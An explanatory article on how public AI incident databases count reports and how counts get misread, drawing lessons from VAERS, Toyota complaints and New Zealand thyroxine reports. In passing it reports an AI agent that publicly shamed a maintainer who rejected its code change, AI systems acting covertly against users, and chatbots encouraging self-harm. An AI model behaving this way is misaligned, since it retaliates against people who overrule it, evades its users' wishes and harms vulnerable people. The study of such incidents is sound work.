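# Designing public AI incident databases that resist misreading and panic

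## What an incident database records, and what a count of reports means

A public AI incident database is a searchable collection of accounts of harm, or near harm, in which an AI system played some part. The events range from fatal car crashes to voice-cloning fraud and invented citations in court filings. Volunteers, researchers or software gather the accounts, mostly from the news. Engineers can use the database to learn how systems fail, and regulators can use it to decide where to look. Other readers want a count, which is hard to interpret because it depends on many things besides how much harm AI is doing.

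A report is one account of an alleged event, such as a news article, a court filing or a submitted form. An incident is the event itself, and one incident may have dozens of reports. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) tells editors to attach a later article or lawsuit about the same event to the existing incident instead of opening a new one. The guide also accepts near misses, which are events that could readily have caused harm if something outside the system had not stopped them. One of its examples is a bank employee stopping a customer who is about to send money to a voice-cloning fraudster. A hazard is a danger that has not yet produced any event, such as a flaw that a researcher has found but nobody has exploited.

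### What spontaneous reporting can and cannot do

Nearly all these databases depend on spontaneous reporting, which means their operators collect whatever people choose to send in or publish rather than following a defined group of users. Drug regulators have long collected reports of suspected side effects this way, and VAERS, the American system for vaccines, does the same. Spontaneous reporting can pick up faults that are too rare to appear in a trial. If a fault harms one user in a million, a trial with ten thousand participants will almost certainly miss it. Among a hundred million users, the same fault will harm about a hundred, and some of them will complain. When several complaints look alike, investigators have a signal, which is a pattern that justifies a closer look but does not establish the cause.

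Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) defend their collection of AI misbehaviour reports in *Scheming in the wild* by comparing it to the Yellow Card scheme, through which British patients report reactions to medicines. They concede that nobody can vouch for every report, but argue that the reports together can suggest hypotheses and show where a sudden cluster deserves attention. In their highest-scoring case, an AI agent offered a code change to matplotlib, a widely used Python library. After the human maintainer rejected the change, the agent wrote and published a blog post shaming the maintainer. One well-documented case shows that this can happen outside a laboratory, but not how often, because nobody knows how many agents had code rejected in the same months and did not publish such a post.

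That missing figure is the denominator. Without it, readers cannot use a collection of reports to calculate how often incidents occur or to compare two products fairly. They also cannot use the reports to show that a harm is absent.

### One count, three unknowns

A raw count runs together how much people use AI, how often the use does harm and how readily the harm comes to light, as Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, point out. Written as a formula:

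**reports = exposure × harm rate × reporting probability**

Exposure is the amount of opportunity for harm, such as miles driven or conversations held. The harm rate is the number of harmful events per unit of exposure. The reporting probability is the chance that a harmful event ends up in the database. "Reports" here means harmful events that get in, each counted once however many articles describe it. The figures in this example are invented:

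| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure (uses) | 100 million | 200 million |
| Harm rate (per million uses) | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Harmful events | 100 | 160 |
| Reporting probability | 5% | 10% |
| Reports | 5 | 16 |

Reports more than triple (2 × 0.8 × 2 = 3.2) even though the risk of harm per use falls by a fifth. A reader who sees only the bottom row will probably think the technology is getting more dangerous. Harmful events did rise, from 100 to 160, so a company spokesman would also be wrong to attribute the whole increase in reports to publicity.

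Suppose, still with invented figures, that in year 3 exposure stays at 200 million and the harm rate doubles to 1.6 per million, but the press loses interest, so the reporting probability drops to 4%. Harmful events double to 320, but only about 13 are reported, fewer than in year 2.

A count of reports depends on the harm rate, the exposure and the reporting probability, all of which are unknown, so estimating the harm rate requires outside information about the other two. Trends are a little easier to estimate than levels. If the reporting probability is low but steady, it cancels out when you divide one year's count by another's, and the count divided by exposure will at least move in the same direction as the harm rate. However, people usually disagree about whether the reporting probability is steady.

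Something like the invented example seems to have happened with chatbots and self-harm. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database for cases in which a chatbot had encouraged, or failed to discourage, suicidal thoughts or self-harm among American users. They found two entries for 2024 and twelve for 2025. They then estimated how many conversations there had been in which users sought support on these subjects, largely by extending OpenAI's published figures for ChatGPT to all chatbots. They estimated that these conversations rose from about 4 million to 12 million, and that those with a harmful response rose from 2.4 million to 4 million. Database entries therefore rose sixfold while harmful conversations rose by a factor of 1.7, and the share of conversations with a harmful response fell from about 60% to a third. These estimates extrapolate a long way from the ChatGPT figures,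 and the researchers claim only medium confidence in them.

The formula also assumes that each entry records a real harm that AI played a part in, and that no harm is entered twice, but databases don't meet these conditions. The same team ran a similar search in the news monitor of the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, and got eight matches for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After they removed duplicates and general articles about the problem, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

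### From event to entry

The reporting probability is the product of several other probabilities. Mengesha and colleagues describe a funnel with six stages: detection, attribution, recording, disclosure, capture and scope. One of their examples is a credit-scoring model that lowers people's scores for living in certain postcodes, in a country where English is not the main language.

Detection comes first, and it is uncertain because an applicant sees their own refusal but not their neighbours'. Attribution requires somebody to recognise that an AI system, and not just a branch manager, played a part in the decision. Then someone has to make a record, and the record has to survive. Disclosure requires the record to reach a person willing to report it, which a bank's lawyers may discourage. Capture depends on whether the database's editors or software find the report, which may be in a small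 newspaper in a language they do not read. Finally, the report must fall within the database's scope, and a long run of slightly unfair decisions may not look like an incident. In the example, no applicant can afford to sue and no journalist writes about the refusals. The bank eventually replaces the model, and nobody ever identifies the pattern.

A fatal robotaxi crash in an American city, by contrast, can pass most of these stages within a day. Differences at each stage multiply. Suppose, again using invented percentages, that one kind of harm has a 90% chance of passing each of six stages and another has a 50% chance. About 53% of cases of the first kind would reach the database, but under 2% of the second. If the two harms were equally common, the first would appear in the count about 34 times as often.

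The harms missing from incident databases tend to be slow, diffuse or hard to trace to a machine, and to fall on people whom reporters seldom cover. Bias cases that surface only through litigation or academic surveys are partly covered. Shaffer Shane and colleagues add that news coverage favours novel and emotive stories, so technical misbehaviour that kills nobody is likely to go unrecorded. Failed attacks rarely become public. Some harms are too private for anyone to report, and others, such as sexual deepfakes, have become so common that a list of individual cases no longer conveys their extent. Legal reporting duties have so far added little to the public record, because most of these reports go to regulators.

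### The main public repositories

The Responsible AI Collaborative, an American nonprofit, runs the AI Incident Database. Anyone may submit a report, and human editors decide whether it belongs to an existing incident or a new one. *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports* (McGregor, 2026) gives the total number of reports in May 2026 as 6,173, and by mid-November the newest incident was number 1828. The founders worked from press and research coverage because AI companies, unlike airlines, had no general duty to report. The database's *Initial Collection Methodology* therefore describes the contents as "public incidents" rather than all the incidents known to have occurred.

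The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor compiles its entries automatically from news coverage. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a commercial service scans more than 150,000 news articles a day and groups those about the same event. Language models then sort the AI-related groups into incidents, hazards and unrelated news. The system adds articles to an event for four days, and later coverage is likely to become a separate entry. The monitor showed about 19,533 incidents and hazards at the start of December 2026. *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media*, an OECD paper, treats the data as a record of where media attention goes, which is the safest reading.

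AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies) has a broader scope and includes controversies as well as incidents. It describes its repository as an independent, open, public interest initiative. The public can propose entries through a form, *Report an AI, algorithmic or automation incident or controversy*, and reviewers check them against the repository's criteria. Reviewers are particularly interested in demonstrable harm and in systems whose secrecy fed a backlash. In *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026) credit AIAAIC with a human-centred view of harm, drawn from more than 2,000 incidents.

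The MIT AI Incident Tracker takes all its reports from the AI Incident Database. According to MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), language models classify these reports under five schemes, including severity, cause and type of risk. The tracker's charts therefore omit any harm that the database has not recorded.

The Loss of Control Observatory looks for AI systems that act covertly or against their users' wishes. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London research organisation, runs it and searches posts on X for screenshots and shared conversations. Shaffer Shane and colleagues studied the period from October 2025 to March 2026, when the search returned 3.39 million posts. A cheap language model cut these to 183,420. A stronger model scored those and found credible evidence in 895, and the team then merged duplicates, leaving 698 incidents. Eastern Eye (2026) reported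 that the year's total had passed 1,600 by August 2026, with most of it coming from software developers describing their own work.

The website hackingincidents.ai covers cyberattacks in which the attackers used AI, or credibly may have. *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026) lists 289 of them from January 2023 to 17 November 2026, taken from the publications of AI companies, security firms, governments and the press. It grades the evidence of AI use as confirmed (146), strong (110) or suspected (33), and states that its counts cover incidents that somebody noticed and wrote up.

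These collections overlap, so agreement between them is weak corroboration. They also draw on one another. For example, the "event" in the OECD monitor's entry *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026) is the Observatory's July total of more than 300 incidents.

### Misreadings in both directions

Readers can mistake a count for a rate or a report for proof. They can also assume that every entry describes a serious event, that a rising count means rising danger, or that a short list is a sign of safety. A good design has to resist all of these misreadings, and correcting one too strongly may encourage another.

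A count of incidents can be mistaken for a rate. Of the 148 incidents that editors added to the AI Incident Database between May and July 2026, at least fifteen concerned Kosovo, which has fewer than two million people. Atherton (2026) explains in *AI Incident Roundup* that there were so many because election deepfakes had prompted a deliberate search back through the local press. Counts can also mislead when used to compare companies. A popular chatbot will have more entries than an obscure one with the same harm rate, and a company that publishes the misuse it discovers raises its own count.

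Atherton and McGregor state that the AI Incident Database records allegations and does not adjudicate them. Calling a system "implicated" means judging that the harm probably would not have happened in much the same way without it, which is a much weaker claim than finding a defect or blaming the developer. Many reports of an incident do not necessarily prove it, since ten newspapers may have rewritten one agency story. Only 57 of the 289 attacks in *AI Hacking Incidents* were reported by two or more independent publishers. But half of the 289 rest on direct evidence, such as company logs or recovered prompts, so it would also be wrong to dismiss all such entries as rumour.

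Each incident gets one number, whatever its size. Incident 1492 in the AI Incident Database is a deadly strike on an Iranian primary school in which an AI targeting system reportedly played a part. Incident 1503 is a name-reading system that reportedly skipped graduates at an Arizona college ceremony. As of late October 2026, the software behind the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* had labelled a supervised experiment an incident because an AI agent guided an injection into a mouse's brain, though no harm was reported. Counting incidents can also understate harm, as with incident 1824, a single entry for a Taiwanese romance scam with more than 20,000 alleged victims.

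Rising counts are harder to judge. The Observatory's monthly incident count rose from 65 to 319 over the study period, a 4.9-fold increase, while the number of posts that passed the first screening grew only 1.7-fold, so a general increase in discussion does not explain the rise well. But Shaffer Shane and colleagues did not divide the count by how much people were using AI agents, so the increase could come from more use, worse behaviour or both. The OECD's front page reports that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news. This is not necessarily reassuring, because the share could fall while harm grew if coverage of product launches and stock prices grew faster.

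A harm can be common even when a database lists few incidents of it. There were twelve entries on chatbots and self-harm in 2025, compared with an estimated four million harmful conversations. Mengesha and colleagues conclude that incident databases cannot measure harms this private, and that measuring them requires population surveys and data from the companies.

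## How reports of vaccine side effects were misread

RotaShield was the first vaccine against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea in infants. Nine months after its approval, American regulators had ten reports of vaccinated infants with intussusception, a blockage in which one segment of the bowel slides inside another. By July 1999 they had only 15, but the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) recommended postponing further doses. It said the evidence suggested a causal link but did not establish one. Researchers then compared vaccinated infants with unvaccinated ones and found that the vaccine did raise the risk of intussusception, and the manufacturer withdrew RotaShield.

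Jake Scott, a physician, retells the episode in *HHS says it wants better evidence on vaccine injuries*, an opinion article for CIDRAP, the University of Minnesota's infectious disease centre. Scott argues that nobody needed to treat 15 reports as 15 confirmed injuries. The reports prompted a comparison, which settled the matter. Most of the misuse since then has come from people citing reports without the comparison.

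### What VAERS accepts and publishes

The reports about RotaShield came from VAERS, the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System, which the CDC and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) have run together since 1990. Anyone can submit a report, including patients and their relatives. The law also requires health workers and manufacturers to report certain events, whether or not they think the vaccine caused them. An "adverse event" is any health problem that follows a vaccination, including a sore arm. Fewer than 15% of American reports meet the regulatory definition of "serious", which includes death, hospitalisation and lasting disability.

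Nobody checks a report before it enters the database. According to FactCheck.org's *What VAERS Can and Can’t Do*, an anaesthetist named James Laidler once reported that a flu vaccine had turned him into the Hulk. The report stayed in the database until someone from VAERS asked his permission to delete it. Obvious hoaxes make up less than 1% of reports. The agencies deliberately accept reports unchecked because they would rather receive many reports of coincidental illness than miss a new side effect.

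In the early years of VAERS, outsiders had to file freedom-of-information requests to see the data. The government put the reports online for download in 2001 and added a search tool in 2006. The accompanying warnings are accurate and fairly plain. *Minimizing public susceptibility to misconceptions about the effects of vaccination* (Jamieson, Jamieson and colleagues, 2023) reproduces the main ones: a report may be "incomplete, inaccurate, coincidental, or unverifiable", and the number of reports alone is not evidence that a vaccine caused a problem, or of how common or severe the problem is. But Susan Ellenberg, a biostatistician who oversaw VAERS at the FDA from 1993 to 2004, told FactCheck.org that people had misused the data "from the very beginning".

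### Ranking lots without their sizes

Manufacturers make vaccines in batches called lots, and each VAERS report can include the lot. Ellenberg recalled that the National Vaccine Information Center, a prominent anti-vaccination group, searched the database for the lots with the most reports and publicised these "hot lots" as potentially more toxic.

Judging a vaccine lot by its number of reports treats a count as a rate. The Department of Health and Human Services explains the mistake by comparing a lot of 100,000 doses with one of 3,000. If every dose is equally likely to lead to a report, the larger lot will get about 33 times as many reports and look that much more dangerous, although the vaccine in both lots is identical.

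Dividing each lot's report count by the lot's size corrects the ranking. The agencies published the counts but could not publish the sizes, which manufacturers treat as proprietary. Officials could explain that lots vary in size, but a suspicious parent had no way to check whether size accounted for a particular lot's position.

In 2003 the National Vaccine Information Center built its own search tool for VAERS data, separate from the official site, and it became popular with activists. Anyone can republish public data without the caveats.

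### Deaths that would have happened anyway

On 5 May 2021 Tucker Carlson, then a Fox News host, told viewers that 3,362 people "apparently died after getting the COVID vaccine" between late December and 23 April. He calculated that this was about 30 deaths a day, added 360 for the twelve days since the data ended, and reached 3,722. He said the true number was almost certainly higher. Jamieson and colleagues recount that he introduced these figures as the "apparent death rate" from the vaccines.

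It was not a death rate, because Carlson had not divided the deaths by the number of people vaccinated. The larger mistake was to treat deaths after vaccination as deaths from vaccination. To separate the two, one has to know roughly how many vaccinated people would have died in the same period without the vaccine. That is the background rate, and the calculation is short:

**expected deaths = people × yearly death rate × fraction of a year**

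Take one million people with a yearly death rate of 1%, and count the deaths in the week after they are vaccinated:

1,000,000 × 0.01 × 1/52 ≈ 190

About 190 of them will die that week by coincidence. If doctors report deaths in the first six weeks instead of the first week, the expected number rises to about 1,150. These deaths would occur even if the vaccine were salt water, and each could produce a truthful report.

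By late April 2021, more than 100 million Americans had received at least one dose. At the same 1% rate, about 19,000 of them would have died within a week of that first dose even if it had been a placebo. This estimate is crude because older people were vaccinated early, which raises the expected number, while doctors may have delayed vaccinating patients who were already dying, which lowers it. Even so, 3,362 reports over four months are not evidence that the vaccines were killing people.

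These figures don't prove safety either. The 19,000 is an estimate of all coincidental deaths, while the 3,362 counts only reported deaths. If most coincidental deaths go unreported, the reported total could include deaths caused by vaccination and still be well below the expected number.

Regulators had found such an effect about three weeks before Carlson's broadcast. In April 2021 they paused the Johnson & Johnson vaccine after six reports of a rare condition that combines blood clots with a low platelet count. These six reports were stronger evidence than thousands of reports of death, because so few cases would have occurred without the vaccine. If a condition strikes one person in 100,000 a year (an invented figure), a million people should have about 0.2 cases a week, so two or three in one week would stand out. The 15 cases of bowel obstruction in 1999 mattered for the same reason.

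The same arithmetic applies to harms that people attribute to AI. A chatbot might have 100 million users with a yearly suicide rate of 14 per 100,000, which is close to the American rate. About 270 of them would then die by suicide in an average week, even if the chatbot had no effect on anyone. Some would have used it on the day they died, and their relatives might find the conversations. The chatbot might have contributed to some of these deaths, but nobody could tell how many from a list of users who died.

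### 19,476 reports and nine deaths

By 7 March 2023, VAERS contained 19,476 reports of death after a Covid vaccination. The CDC had by then identified nine deaths that it considered causally associated with a vaccine, all involving Johnson & Johnson's. Anyone who cited the number of reports as the death toll overstated the established total by a factor of more than 2,000.

Investigators had established that vaccination caused nine of the reported deaths, but that did not prove the other 19,467 were coincidences. Tom Shimabukuro, then director of the CDC's Immunization Safety Office, told FactCheck.org that a report usually contains too little information to show whether the vaccine was the cause. The number of deaths attributed to vaccination can also change. In late April 2021, the CDC stated publicly that its review had found no evidence that vaccination contributed to any death. More recently,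 FDA officials have attributed some children's deaths to Covid vaccines, in a review that other experts dispute.

Readers can be alarmed if they see only the raw total, or falsely reassured if they see only the confirmed total. They also need to know at least how many cases investigators have examined and how many they could not resolve. Confirming nine cases after examining 500 is very different from confirming nine after examining all 19,476.

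### Multiplying by a guess

Critics of VAERS often argue that it misses most injuries. It does miss many, including nearly all injuries of some kinds. Scott, who opposes the government's current plans for the system, concedes that it captures only a fraction of what happens after vaccination, and says that anyone who has filled in the form during a clinic day understands why.

Some people mistakenly try to correct for underreporting by multiplying the VAERS totals. One web page that Jamieson and colleagues collected reports an estimate of 20 million dead and 2.2 billion injured, which the person who produced it had reached in this way. People often justify large multipliers by citing a 2010 report from Harvard Pilgrim Health Care, an American health insurer, which put the share of vaccine adverse events that people report at under 1%. Michael Klompas, who co-wrote the report, told FactCheck.org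 that the figure includes sore arms, tiredness and other mild, expected reactions that are not worth reporting.

Researchers have estimated what share of a few specific adverse events is reported to VAERS. *What VAERS Can and Can't Do* collects these estimates, and the last column of the table below converts each one into the number of actual events per report.

| Event | Share captured by VAERS | Events per report |
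|---|---|---|
| Polio caused by the oral polio vaccine | 68% | 1.5 |
| Bowel obstruction after RotaShield | 47% | 2.1 |
| Anaphylaxis (a severe allergic reaction), by vaccine | 13% to 76% | 1.3 to 7.7 |
| Rash after the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine | under 1% | over 100 |

VAERS therefore missed about half the cases even in its best-known success. It still detected the problem, because a signal can appear without a complete count. The table also shows why no single multiplier can correct for underreporting. The correct factor for a rash is at least 60 times the correct factor for paralytic polio. Applying the rash factor to deaths produces an absurd answer, since multiplying the 19,476 reported deaths by 100 gives nearly two million.

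Even with the right factor, that calculation would be wrong, because multiplication scales up the coincidences along with the injuries. If 95 of every 100 reports describe something the vaccine did not cause, multiplying by ten produces 950 spurious injuries and 50 real ones. A multiplier is defensible when someone has measured it for that event and product, and most of the reports are genuine cases. Almost nobody has made such measurements for AI incidents, so readers should ask which harms are meant when someone says a database "captures only 1% of harms".

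### What writers did with the data

The examples so far might be unrepresentative, since fact-checkers collect the worst ones. Jamieson and colleagues, who work with the Annenberg Public Policy Center, tried to measure how people writing online generally used VAERS. They searched an archive for English-language items from March 2020 to April 2023 that contained the acronym, and found 6,993. They drew 100 at random from the 2,462 that somebody had liked, shared or commented on. Eight had disappeared, and three coders classified the other 92.

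Of the 92 items, the coders judged that 77 (84%) asserted or assumed that vaccines are unsafe and 15 treated them as safe. Only 24 items (26%) described the nature of the data accurately, and half of those were fact-checks.

The 84% figure probably somewhat overstates the share of items that argued vaccines were unsafe, because the coders counted a bare list of VAERS reports as "unsafe" even if the writer drew no conclusion. The sample covers only the items that drew a response from readers, not all 6,993, though those may be the more useful group for someone designing a database. Neither percentage measures what readers came to believe, which the centre studied in separate opinion surveys before proposing a new name for the system.

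Only 15 items treated vaccines as safe, although 24 described the data accurately, so at least nine described the data accurately and still treated vaccines as unsafe. One writer noted that reports do not show a vaccine was responsible, and explained that the remark was included to avoid triggering the fact-checkers. Persuading people to repeat the official caveat is therefore a weak goal, because a writer can include it and still reach the conclusion it was meant to prevent.

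### When publicity produces reports

News coverage also changes how many reports arrive. When reports rise because of publicity, a new duty to report or a payment, rather than because of more harm, the rise is called stimulated reporting.

In 1998, Andrew Wakefield and colleagues published a paper in *The Lancet*, since retracted, that suggested a link between the MMR vaccine and autism. Paul Offit, a vaccine expert at the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia, counts more than 24 later studies that found no link (*RFK Jr.’s Next Move*, 2026). Motta and Stecula (2021), in *Quantifying the effect of Wakefield et al. (1998) on skepticism about MMR vaccine safety in the U.S.*, compared monthly VAERS reports about MMR before and after the paper appeared. Reports rose significantly afterward, and American news coverage of the vaccine became more negative. They suggest that the paper may have increased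 reports through this coverage. The timing supports this but doesn't rule out other causes, so the role of the coverage is less certain than the rise in reports.

Frightening stories about a vaccine lead more parents to connect a child's illness with it. Some of them file reports, and the higher count leads to more such stories. This loop can occur even if every parent is honest, and it is hard to detect from the database alone. Lawsuits can have a similar effect, and researchers have found that litigation raises VAERS reporting even for conditions that vaccines do not cause.

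Covid vaccines drew far more reports than earlier vaccines, and many people concluded that they must be more dangerous. But health workers had also given an enormous number of doses in a short time, starting with older and sicker people, who have more medical problems in any given week. The law required health workers to report every serious event after a Covid vaccine, but only selected events after most other vaccines. Covid vaccines also received intense publicity, and reports had risen greatly even for the 2009 swine flu vaccine, which received much less attention.

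### The October 2026 plan to collect more reports

The American government now proposes to increase reporting of suspected vaccine injuries. On 8 October 2026, HHS (2026) announced measures on vaccine injuries. The Jerusalem Post's *US health secretary Kennedy launches new push on vaccine injuries*, a Reuters story, describes four: a clinic at the National Institutes of Health for people who report health problems after vaccination, payment to doctors for reporting suspected injuries to VAERS, an update to VAERS, and a requirement that electronic health records capture vaccine-related adverse events.

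Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, founded an anti-vaccine group before taking office. He justifies the plan by saying that officials must listen to families who report injuries and not "dismiss or gaslight them", and that this will win back public trust. In a statement for KFF Health News' *What RFK Jr. Isn’t Talking About*, HHS spokesperson Emily Hilliard accused the CDC of suppressing information about vaccine injuries and called the existing system, VAERS, "designed to fail". She promised surveillance that would measure risks and benefits accurately, but did not respond when KFF Health News asked for details.

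Part of the case for the plan is strong. Vaccines do injure some people, and the federal compensation programme has awarded roughly $5 billion for about 12,300 claims since 1988. Doctors find the VAERS form a nuisance, and Scott supports making the system easier to use, including by phone. He has little objection to more complete reporting for its own sake.

Scott objects to the payment and the clinic, arguing that both collect claims that vaccines caused injuries without verifying them, so recorded injuries will rise whether or not actual injuries do. David Gorski, a physician and longtime critic of the anti-vaccine movement, objects that HHS opened the clinic without announcing a budget, structure or leadership. *RFK Jr. is definitely coming for your vaccines (part 12)* (Gorski, 2026) calls the clinic a likely sham.

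The payment appears to be one that the Medicare agency, CMS, proposed in July. AAFP's *Summary of the CY 2027 Medicare Physician Fee Schedule Proposed Rule* (2026), written for American family doctors, describes an extra fee for each 15 minutes that a clinician spends diagnosing and treating vaccine adverse effects. To collect it, the clinician must document that the problem followed a vaccination and assess the patient to rule out other causes. This partly answers Scott, since a doctor who has looked for other causes will probably send in a better report than one who has not. But one doctor with one patient can rarely exclude coincidence, and the fee is for treating an adverse effect, which gives the doctor some reason to find one. These terms come from the proposal and may differ from those in the final fee schedule, which CMS issued on 4 November 2026.

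Offit objects more to Kennedy being in charge than to the measures themselves. Offit denies that scientists dismissed safety concerns, and lists five cases in which they confirmed that a vaccine was causing rare harm, from paralysis after the 1976 swine flu vaccine to heart inflammation after the Covid vaccines. He predicts that Kennedy will manipulate the new data to show that vaccines cause chronic disease. A similar worry had already arisen inside the government. Peter Marks, who left as the FDA's vaccine chief in 2025, attributed his departure partly to his attempts to keep Kennedy from getting unrestricted access to VAERS. According to Fierce Pharma's *In compensation push, HHS gears up to draft COVID vaccine injury table*, Marks was willing to make the system more transparent but feared what Kennedy's team would do with broad access.

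The health records could be the most useful part. The CDC's Vaccine Safety Datalink already uses such records to compare illness in vaccinated and unvaccinated people, which VAERS cannot do. Dated records of every diagnosis and vaccination would allow more of these comparisons. A "vaccine-related" box for doctors to tick would mostly add more claims that a vaccine caused an illness.

If CMS does pay for reports, each paid report should be marked so that analysts can track the unpaid ones separately, although some doctors who used to report without pay would move into the paid group. Without the mark, nobody could tell whether a jump in VAERS reports in 2027 came from the vaccines or from the fee.

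## What cars, medicines, aircraft and medical devices show about publicity and secrecy

Investigators can sometimes work out afterwards why reports jumped. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) largely did this for complaints about Toyota cars, partly because it had both the date of each event and the date each complaint arrived.

### Toyota's surge in complaints

NHTSA invites car owners to report faults and posts their complaints online as it receives them, removing only personal details and swearing. In August 2009 four people died near San Diego in a Lexus, a Toyota brand, after a floor mat trapped the accelerator pedal. Toyota announced a recall over floor mats that October and another over sticking pedals in January 2010. Congressional committees held seven hearings in the next four months. NHTSA received about 38,000 complaints of all kinds in 2009 and more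 than 65,000 in 2010.

For NHTSA's *Technical Assessment of Toyota Electronic Throttle Control (ETC) Systems* (2011), staff searched ten years of records for "unintended acceleration", a term that covered everything from an uneven idle to a car that would not stop on a motorway. They found about 3,000 such complaints about Toyotas, of which 71% arrived after the October 2009 recall and 43% in February and March 2010 alone.

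The dates helped explain the surge. Over the decade, owners filed 64% of complaints within a month of the event. In early 2010, only 42% of complaints about unintended acceleration were filed that soon, and 26% concerned events more than a year old. Complaints about other manufacturers and unrelated faults rose too. Complaints about recent events must also have risen, because the total grew so steeply, but the dates cannot show whether that rise came from more incidents or quicker reporting. NHTSA concluded that publicity was the major cause of the surge. An AI incident database that stores only publication dates could not support this analysis, which also requires the date of each incident.

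### The death toll

Between January 2000 and the October 2009 recall, NHTSA received 11 complaints about fatal crashes that might have involved unintended acceleration in a Toyota. It received another 39 in the next five months, about 80 times the earlier monthly rate. Half of the new complaints concerned crashes more than two years old. In May 2010, when the complaints covered 89 deaths, CBS News reported in a headline that unintended acceleration had killed 89 people.

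By the end of 2010 there were 75 complaints about fatal crashes, covering 93 deaths. NHTSA traced one of these crashes to the vehicle, the San Diego crash that killed four people. It traced one more fatal crash to a trapped pedal, but nobody had filed a complaint about it. Only 21 complaints specifically alleged unintended acceleration. Some of the others came from relatives who were looking for an explanation years later. Police thought drink or drugs was the main factor in 12 crashes, a medical condition may have caused 11, and evidence suggested that the driver pressed the wrong pedal in four.

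That leaves more than 40 crashes that NHTSA had not explained. The agency acknowledged that in most cases it had found no substantial evidence either way. As with the deaths reported to VAERS, a page that gave separate figures for alleged, confirmed and unresolved cases would have been harder to turn into the CBS headline.

### What the crash recorders and NASA found

Many drivers reported that their brakes had failed when the car surged. Investigators could check this in cars that had a recorder logging pedal use in the last seconds before a crash, but not by reading more complaints. NHTSA investigated 58 Toyota Camry crashes, chosen because it expected to find this data. *The Safety Promise and Challenge of Automotive Electronics*, a National Academies review by a panel of outside experts, reports that investigators set aside 18 crashes that had no usable data or did not look like unintended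 acceleration. A floor mat had trapped the pedal in one of the remaining 40. In the other 39, they concluded that the driver had most likely pressed the accelerator instead of the brake. The recorders showed no braking in 29 of these and only very late braking in six more.

These were not a random sample of the complaints, so the proportions may not hold for all of them. Still, they show that a sincere first-hand account can be wrong about the central fact. The nearest equivalent of the crash recorder for an AI incident is the system's log, such as the full conversation with a chatbot. Editors should record whether anyone has seen the log.

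A finding that the driver pressed the wrong pedal does not entirely clear the manufacturer. In the 1980s the Audi 5000 attracted 556 complaints of unintended acceleration per 100,000 cars, against an average of 28 for all makes. Television coverage inflated the Audi figure, and investigators concluded that drivers had pressed the wrong pedal. But they also suspected that the pedal layout confused drivers and that surges in the engine's idle speed startled them. The National Academies panel accepted NHTSA's reasoning about driver error and added that such a finding should not stop investigators from asking whether the vehicle's design contributed. An AI incident attributed to "user error" needs the same question asked about the system's design.

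NHTSA also commissioned NASA to look for an electronic cause. NASA's engineers found that two particular faults in the pedal sensors, occurring together, could in theory open the throttle wide without triggering the car's fault detection. Single faults should be far more common, and the car does detect them, so if double faults were causing crashes, there should also have been many repairs for single faults. Warranty records showed fewer of these repairs than there were complaints of powerful acceleration, so NASA judged the electronics an unlikely cause.

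That argument is good but is not proof, and NASA's team acknowledged that no practical amount of testing can guarantee faultless software. Ray LaHood, the transportation secretary, was less careful, announcing that "the verdict is in". Safety Research & Strategies, a consultancy that criticised the investigation, objected that it covered few vehicles and components, that Toyota had influenced it heavily and that much of it remained secret. In October 2013, according to doc.surf's *2009–2011 Toyota vehicle recalls*, a jury found that defects in the electronic throttle could have caused unintended acceleration. That finding about one crash does not show that electronics explain thousands of complaints. The National Academies panel considered the larger question and found that NHTSA was justified in closing its investigation.

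The complaints were still useful. In 2007, before the publicity, analysts noticed five unusual ones in which the cars had been travelling fast and the acceleration lasted. Interviews and inspections pointed to the floor mats and led to a first, inadequate recall. In late 2009, during the publicity, a complaint about a pedal that returned slowly helped reveal the sticking-pedal defect. In both cases, analysts learned more from the details of a few complaints than from the total number.

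### New Zealand's thyroxine tablets

Publicity had a more complicated effect in New Zealand, where about 70,000 people take thyroxine because their thyroid glands make too little of it. In 2007 the manufacturer of Eltroxin, then the only thyroxine brand the government funded, changed the tablet's inactive ingredients, size and markings, but not its active ingredient.

The national monitoring centre had received 14 reports about thyroxine since 1973, then received 663 about the new tablets between October 2007 and the end of August 2008. According to Medsafe's *The Eltroxin formulation change*, an analysis by the centre's director, 622 of the 663 followed newspaper and television coverage that began around mid-June. Monthly reports peaked at 492 in September and fell to 21 in November, after officials had announced that other brands were coming.

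In *Impact of television coverage on the number and type of symptoms reported*, Faasse, Gamble and colleagues compared daily reports in the month before and the month after each of three television stories.

| Television story | Median reports a day, before | Median reports a day, after |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 13.5 |
| Second | 6 | 18.5 |
| Third | 12 | 15.5 (not a statistically significant rise) |

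They also tracked seven symptoms that the stories had mentioned. Reports of these symptoms rose more than reports overall after the first story, and were the only ones to rise significantly after the second. The coverage therefore seems to have affected both how many people reported symptoms and which symptoms they reported.

This could happen in at least three ways. Viewers who already had a symptom from the tablets might have recognised it and reported it, which would raise the reporting probability. Others might have blamed the tablets for a headache they would have had anyway, which would add reports of harm that the product did not cause. The coverage might also have made some people ill, since expecting a side effect can produce real symptoms (the nocebo effect). The harm itself would then rise, but because of the news rather than the ingredients. The study cannot separate these three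 effects.

A later New Zealand case suggests that television's influence was not peculiar to thyroxine. *The Effect of Television and Print News Stories on the Nocebo Responding* covers a switch to a generic version of the antidepressant venlafaxine. Reports averaged 6 a month before any coverage, 25.5 after print stories and about 79 in months with television stories.

The monitoring centre's director nevertheless concluded that there was a real problem with Eltroxin. Forty-one reports had arrived in the eight months before the main coverage, compared with 14 in the previous three decades. Patients described their symptoms in their own words, without the stock phrases expected from people repeating a broadcast. In 92 reports the patient improved after stopping the new tablets, and in 30 the symptoms returned when the patient started again. These changes are stronger evidence than timing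 alone. However, patients could see which tablet they were taking, so expectation might still have played a part.

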